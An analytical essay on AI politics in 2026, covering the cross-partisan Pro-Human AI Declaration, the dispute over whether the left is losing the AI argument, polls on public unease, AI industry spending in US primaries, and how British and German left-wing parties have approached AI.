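The broadest alliance so far has formed around a statement of principles. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, brought religious leaders, unions, progressives and conservatives together in New Orleans. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) rejects a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (AFP, 2026) lists the declaration's five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, human agency and liberty, and corporate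 accountability. The institute counts 33 principles in the declaration, while AFP counts 34.

The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the progressive group Public Citizen and Bannon, according to Dawn. The themes are general enough that nobody had to give up much to sign. The teachers' union could sign because of classrooms and jobs, and someone who fears superintelligence could sign because of the first theme. "Keeping humans in charge" leaves open which humans, and Casar and Bannon disagree about that.

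Some people on the left object to any cooperation with the far right. Spitfire News described a Humans First event where the audience seemed mostly liberal, with some wearing clothes supporting Zohran Mamdani, the socialist mayor of New York. The three organisers who spoke had all worked in left-wing campaigns. Another organiser, Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's podcast who had voted for Trump, sat in a back corner and did not speak. Critics fear that such alliances make people like Bannon respectable and draw left-wing activists into the far right's movement.

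Defenders can answer that supporting one law with someone doesn't mean accepting the rest of their politics, and that Congress rarely passes important laws without votes from both parties. This is convincing for a narrow demand, such as testing a model before its release, but less so for a lasting movement, because the allies would soon have to decide what AI may be used for. The State Department already uses AI to find foreigners whose visas it wants to cancel. A law written to please Bannon might keep an unsafe chatbot off the market but let that programme continue.

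### Whether the left is losing the argument

In February 2026 several writers argued over whether the left had anything useful to say about AI. Dan Kagan-Kans started the debate in Transformer by quoting Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had written that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future. Kagan-Kans agreed, and blamed left-wing intellectuals far more than politicians. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, told him that his constituents worried about what AI could do and did not dismiss it.

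Kagan-Kans thinks the intellectuals went wrong because researchers who expected fast progress left universities for companies, which had the enormous computing power they needed. The academics who remained were more sceptical on average, and left-wing readers trust academics more than companies. He thinks the exodus also made the companies too optimistic. On the right, he says, people who want to speed AI up and people who want to stop it at least agree that the technology is real.

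Kagan-Kans fears that the left will miss AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told him that people who believe in active government should be asking how AI could improve public services. He also cites a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI every day for work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. The survey measures use of the tools rather than understanding of them, but campaigns that refuse a useful tool may still lose votes as a result.

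His quotations from left-wing magazines support his criticism of them, but "abdicated" is too strong for the left as a whole. Jacobin had put AI and extinction on its cover two years earlier, and Sanders was already warning Congress. The charge became even harder to support after September, when Jacobin and The Nation both published writers who took the danger seriously.

In his reply, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, Brian Merchant pointed out that most Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions were often stopping data centres, and that the public had cheered the Hollywood strikers. Laws to restrain AI had found majority support in New York, Colorado and California. He suspected that people who called the left ignorant wanted to change the subject. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer Kagan-Kans, whose criticism could be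 right whatever his motives.

Merchant is right about public opinion, but he has more trouble showing that the left produced it. He admits that AI executives helped by saying publicly that they meant to automate the world's jobs. Republicans also say that AI is moving too fast, and presumably they read few left-wing critics. Public support has not always led to legislation, either. In California, Gavin Newsom vetoed the unions' bill on automated management. In New York, according to an American Prospect report quoted in The Nation (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote an AI safety bill in language that technology companies favoured.

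In Aftermath, Gita Jackson rejected the idea that the left hates technology. She wrote that every leftist she knows loves high-speed rail or mRNA vaccines, but hates being exploited. This is a good answer to the charge that the left fears all new inventions. But Kagan-Kans complained mainly that the left underestimated AI, and Jackson confirmed this by insisting that language models are "just fancy pattern-matching machines".

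Catherine Bracy, who runs the campaign group TechEquity, agreed with parts of both sides. She leads a Californian coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups, so she knew that the left had an agenda. But she thought that much of the left's progress with the public was due to the industry's bad behaviour. She argued that it hardly matters politically whether human-level AI is close, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a story about what that means for people.

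She thinks the right already has one. It talks about children's attention, chatbots that replace a loving partner, and the dignity of work, while the left talks about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism". She attended the meeting in New Orleans, and had never met 97% of the people there before. A mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot moved her to tears, and she wondered why her own work had never addressed such things.

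Bracy's advice is plausible, but some evidence counts against it. Daly reports that anger about electricity prices was a key factor in Democratic victories in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025. Those candidates won with a plain economic complaint, without discussing what it means to be human. The best test of Bracy's claim would be an experiment that randomly assigns voters to hear a message about either family and dignity or corporate power. Her point that the distance to human-level AI doesn't matter also applies better to slogans than to laws, because a legislator choosing between a ban on superintelligence and a rule about automated hiring needs to know which danger is near.

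Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, called the left's talk about AI "a collection of irritable mental gestures in search of a consistent theme". He said the left had to either try to preserve human jobs, even where machines were cheaper, or accept automation and tax the profits to pay everyone an income.

Casar has since proposed one answer, a bill to create jobs, and Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund goes some way towards the other. A government can combine the two by taxing AI's profits and spending some of the money on jobs. But a left-wing government would face a conflict if protecting jobs made AI less profitable, because the public's shares would then be worth less.

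### What the polls show

Polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that majorities in both parties held that view. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) found more negative than positive views in all five surveys it compared. It also reports the result of a Quinnipiac poll on human survival. Sanders quotes an earlier Quinnipiac poll in the Wall Street Journal, and Common Dreams cites Gallup and a poll of working-class voters by Justice Research Group.

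| Poll | Who answered | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | 64% said AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Americans | 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |
| Quinnipiac, earlier in 2026 | Americans | 70% expected fewer jobs, 55% expected more harm than good, and 65% opposed new data centres in their community |
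| Gallup, September 2025 | US adults | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly |
| Justice Research Group, June 2026 | Working-class voters | 73% worried about job losses, and 62% feared effects on themselves or people close to them |

A poll's result can depend more on how a question is worded than on who is asked. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, with a sampling error of about three percentage points, and found that more than eight in ten wanted human oversight of AI. But respondents had to choose between pairs of opposing statements, and the institute was promoting the principles it asked about. Nearly everyone will choose human control over an unrestricted race, and their answers don't show how much they would give up for it.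 Gallup's question is better because it mentions a trade-off, slower development.

People can fear both extinction and unemployment. If 73% are concerned about human survival and 70% expect fewer jobs, at least 43% must hold both views (73 + 70 − 100). This is only a rough minimum, because Quinnipiac asked the two questions in different months. National totals also don't show what left-wing voters think. AP-NORC's results by party show only that worry about AI's speed isn't limited to the left.

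Most of these answers would fit any of the camps. People might say that AI is developing too fast because they fear losing control of it, think investors are being reckless, or have seen their electricity bills go up. The question about survival separates the camps better, since a person who thought AI was only autocomplete would have no reason to worry. The 73% therefore suggests that the bubble camp has not persuaded most Americans that AI is too weak to be dangerous. It doesn't show that they agree with Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, since people can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think is very unlikely.

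The result that best fits AI populism comes from the earlier Quinnipiac poll, in which only 5% of Americans thought that the people and organisations leading AI's development represented their interests. People can distrust them whatever they think of the technology, which makes this the easiest kind of distrust for Casar to use.

Worry about AI doesn't always lead to action. In September, Dan La Botz wrote in International Viewpoint that there was still no mass public response to the threats from AI, although many communities were protesting against data centres. People seem more willing to act when the effects are visible or add to their bills.

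### Congress and the 2026 elections

Politicians were slow to respond to this unease. In August 2026, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* complained that the party had offered only scattered proposals, usually from its left wing, and that most Democrats had ignored them. Asked what Democrats would do differently if they controlled Congress, Senator Ed Markey said they would hold hearings. Axios also noted that AI was not a top issue for most voters, apart from its link with electricity costs. This helps explain how politicians could neglect something most people dislike.

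In December 2025, The Nation described a split in the Democratic Party between economic populists who wanted to restrain the AI industry and leaders who were close to it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a leading member of the party's new AI commission, owned more than $40 million of Microsoft stock.

The same month as the Axios article, Salon published a commentary saying the Senate was ignoring Sanders's warnings. That began to change within weeks. On 16 September, Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic eight days earlier, and several senators had already reacted in public. It is hard to say how much of their new interest was due to Sanders and how much to Coxon and the July break-in.

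The most expensive test of AI populism was Alex Bores's 2026 campaign in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores had written a state law on AI that much of the industry opposed. Leading the Future, the political network funded by AI investors, spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary. Groups partly funded by Anthropic then spent more than $10 million to support him, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, promised another $3.5 million.

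Bores lost on 23 June to another state assembly member, Micah Lasher. WDBO's *A Kennedy scion loses in a crowded, pricey New York City congressional* (2026) quotes his concession speech, in which he blamed "a handful of oligarchs" who wanted to make an example of him. But groups backed by AI money spent more for him than against him, so the quarrel was not simply between the people and the AI industry. AI companies want different rules, and a populist who treats them as a single enemy will find it hard to explain why some of them support him.

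One primary can't show whether the attacks worked. Lasher had long experience in government and had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, so he might have won anyway. But Bores's loss is some evidence against the theory that attacks by AI companies help the candidates they target, although the advertisements may have helped him by less than he needed to win.

Leading the Future had mixed results elsewhere. By August, the two candidates it had spent the most to support were Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, both former members of Congress from Illinois. It spent more than $1 million on each, according to Common Dreams. Jackson lost his primary and Bean won hers. White's account of the November results is titled *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Even without winning seats, a few million dollars spent in one district may keep candidates in many others from talking about AI.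 Casar told Politico that consultants were advising candidates not to mention AI in case the industry attacked them.

Casar wants Democrats to refuse the AI industry's money, which he predicts will become as "toxic" to their voters as money from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Candidates who follow his advice will have less to spend, but he thinks the trust they gain will be worth more. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, so they will have to agree on more than holding hearings.

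### Britain and Germany

Some British progressives admire the energy of the American campaign but don't want to copy it. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, published in spring 2026, praises Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez for taking public fears seriously, and rejects the view that AI is fancy autocomplete or will disappoint like crypto. But it argues that resisting AI "just doesn't work for a country like the UK", which depends on services and on American technology investment. It says that if Britain restricted AI, the country would lose money and influence while companies in San Francisco carried on. The article instead proposes sharing the gains, protecting workers from sudden job losses and pushing companies to pollute less.

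Britain's weakness is a good argument against a purely British halt to development, which would hardly slow the leading companies. It is less persuasive against British rules on how employers and officials use AI, because companies that want British customers would have to follow them. LabourList's own plan also carries a risk, because AI companies can threaten to leave whenever a government that depends on their investment tries to tax them.

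In Germany, left-wing parties have given AI a much smaller place in their campaigns. Kayser-Bril found in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI* that the Social Democrats' 2024 manifesto called for gains from digital technology to be used to shorten working hours, but that the party had dropped this demand by 2025. Die Linke said near the end of a 60-page manifesto that the benefits of AI and robots should be "shared fairly". Tobias Woelki, one of its elected officials, said the party had concentrated on discrimination, surveillance and automated management because voters found them more tangible, but had begun to pay more attention to who owns AI.

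An older left-wing tradition welcomes automation. In *Inventing the Future*, the academics Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams called for full automation and a universal basic income, so that people could work less. Williams told Kayser-Bril that this would require public control of AI, presumably through the state or an international body. The idea is less radical than it sounds, because European governments once controlled radio and television.

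Kayser-Bril doubts there will be much to share. He says generative AI cannot replace people on any meaningful scale, and points out that European productivity has declined since 2020. But the pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine also affected productivity in those years, so the decline is poor evidence about AI. He also suggests that if the left took AI into public ownership, it might end up with something more like nuclear waste than a nuclear power station.
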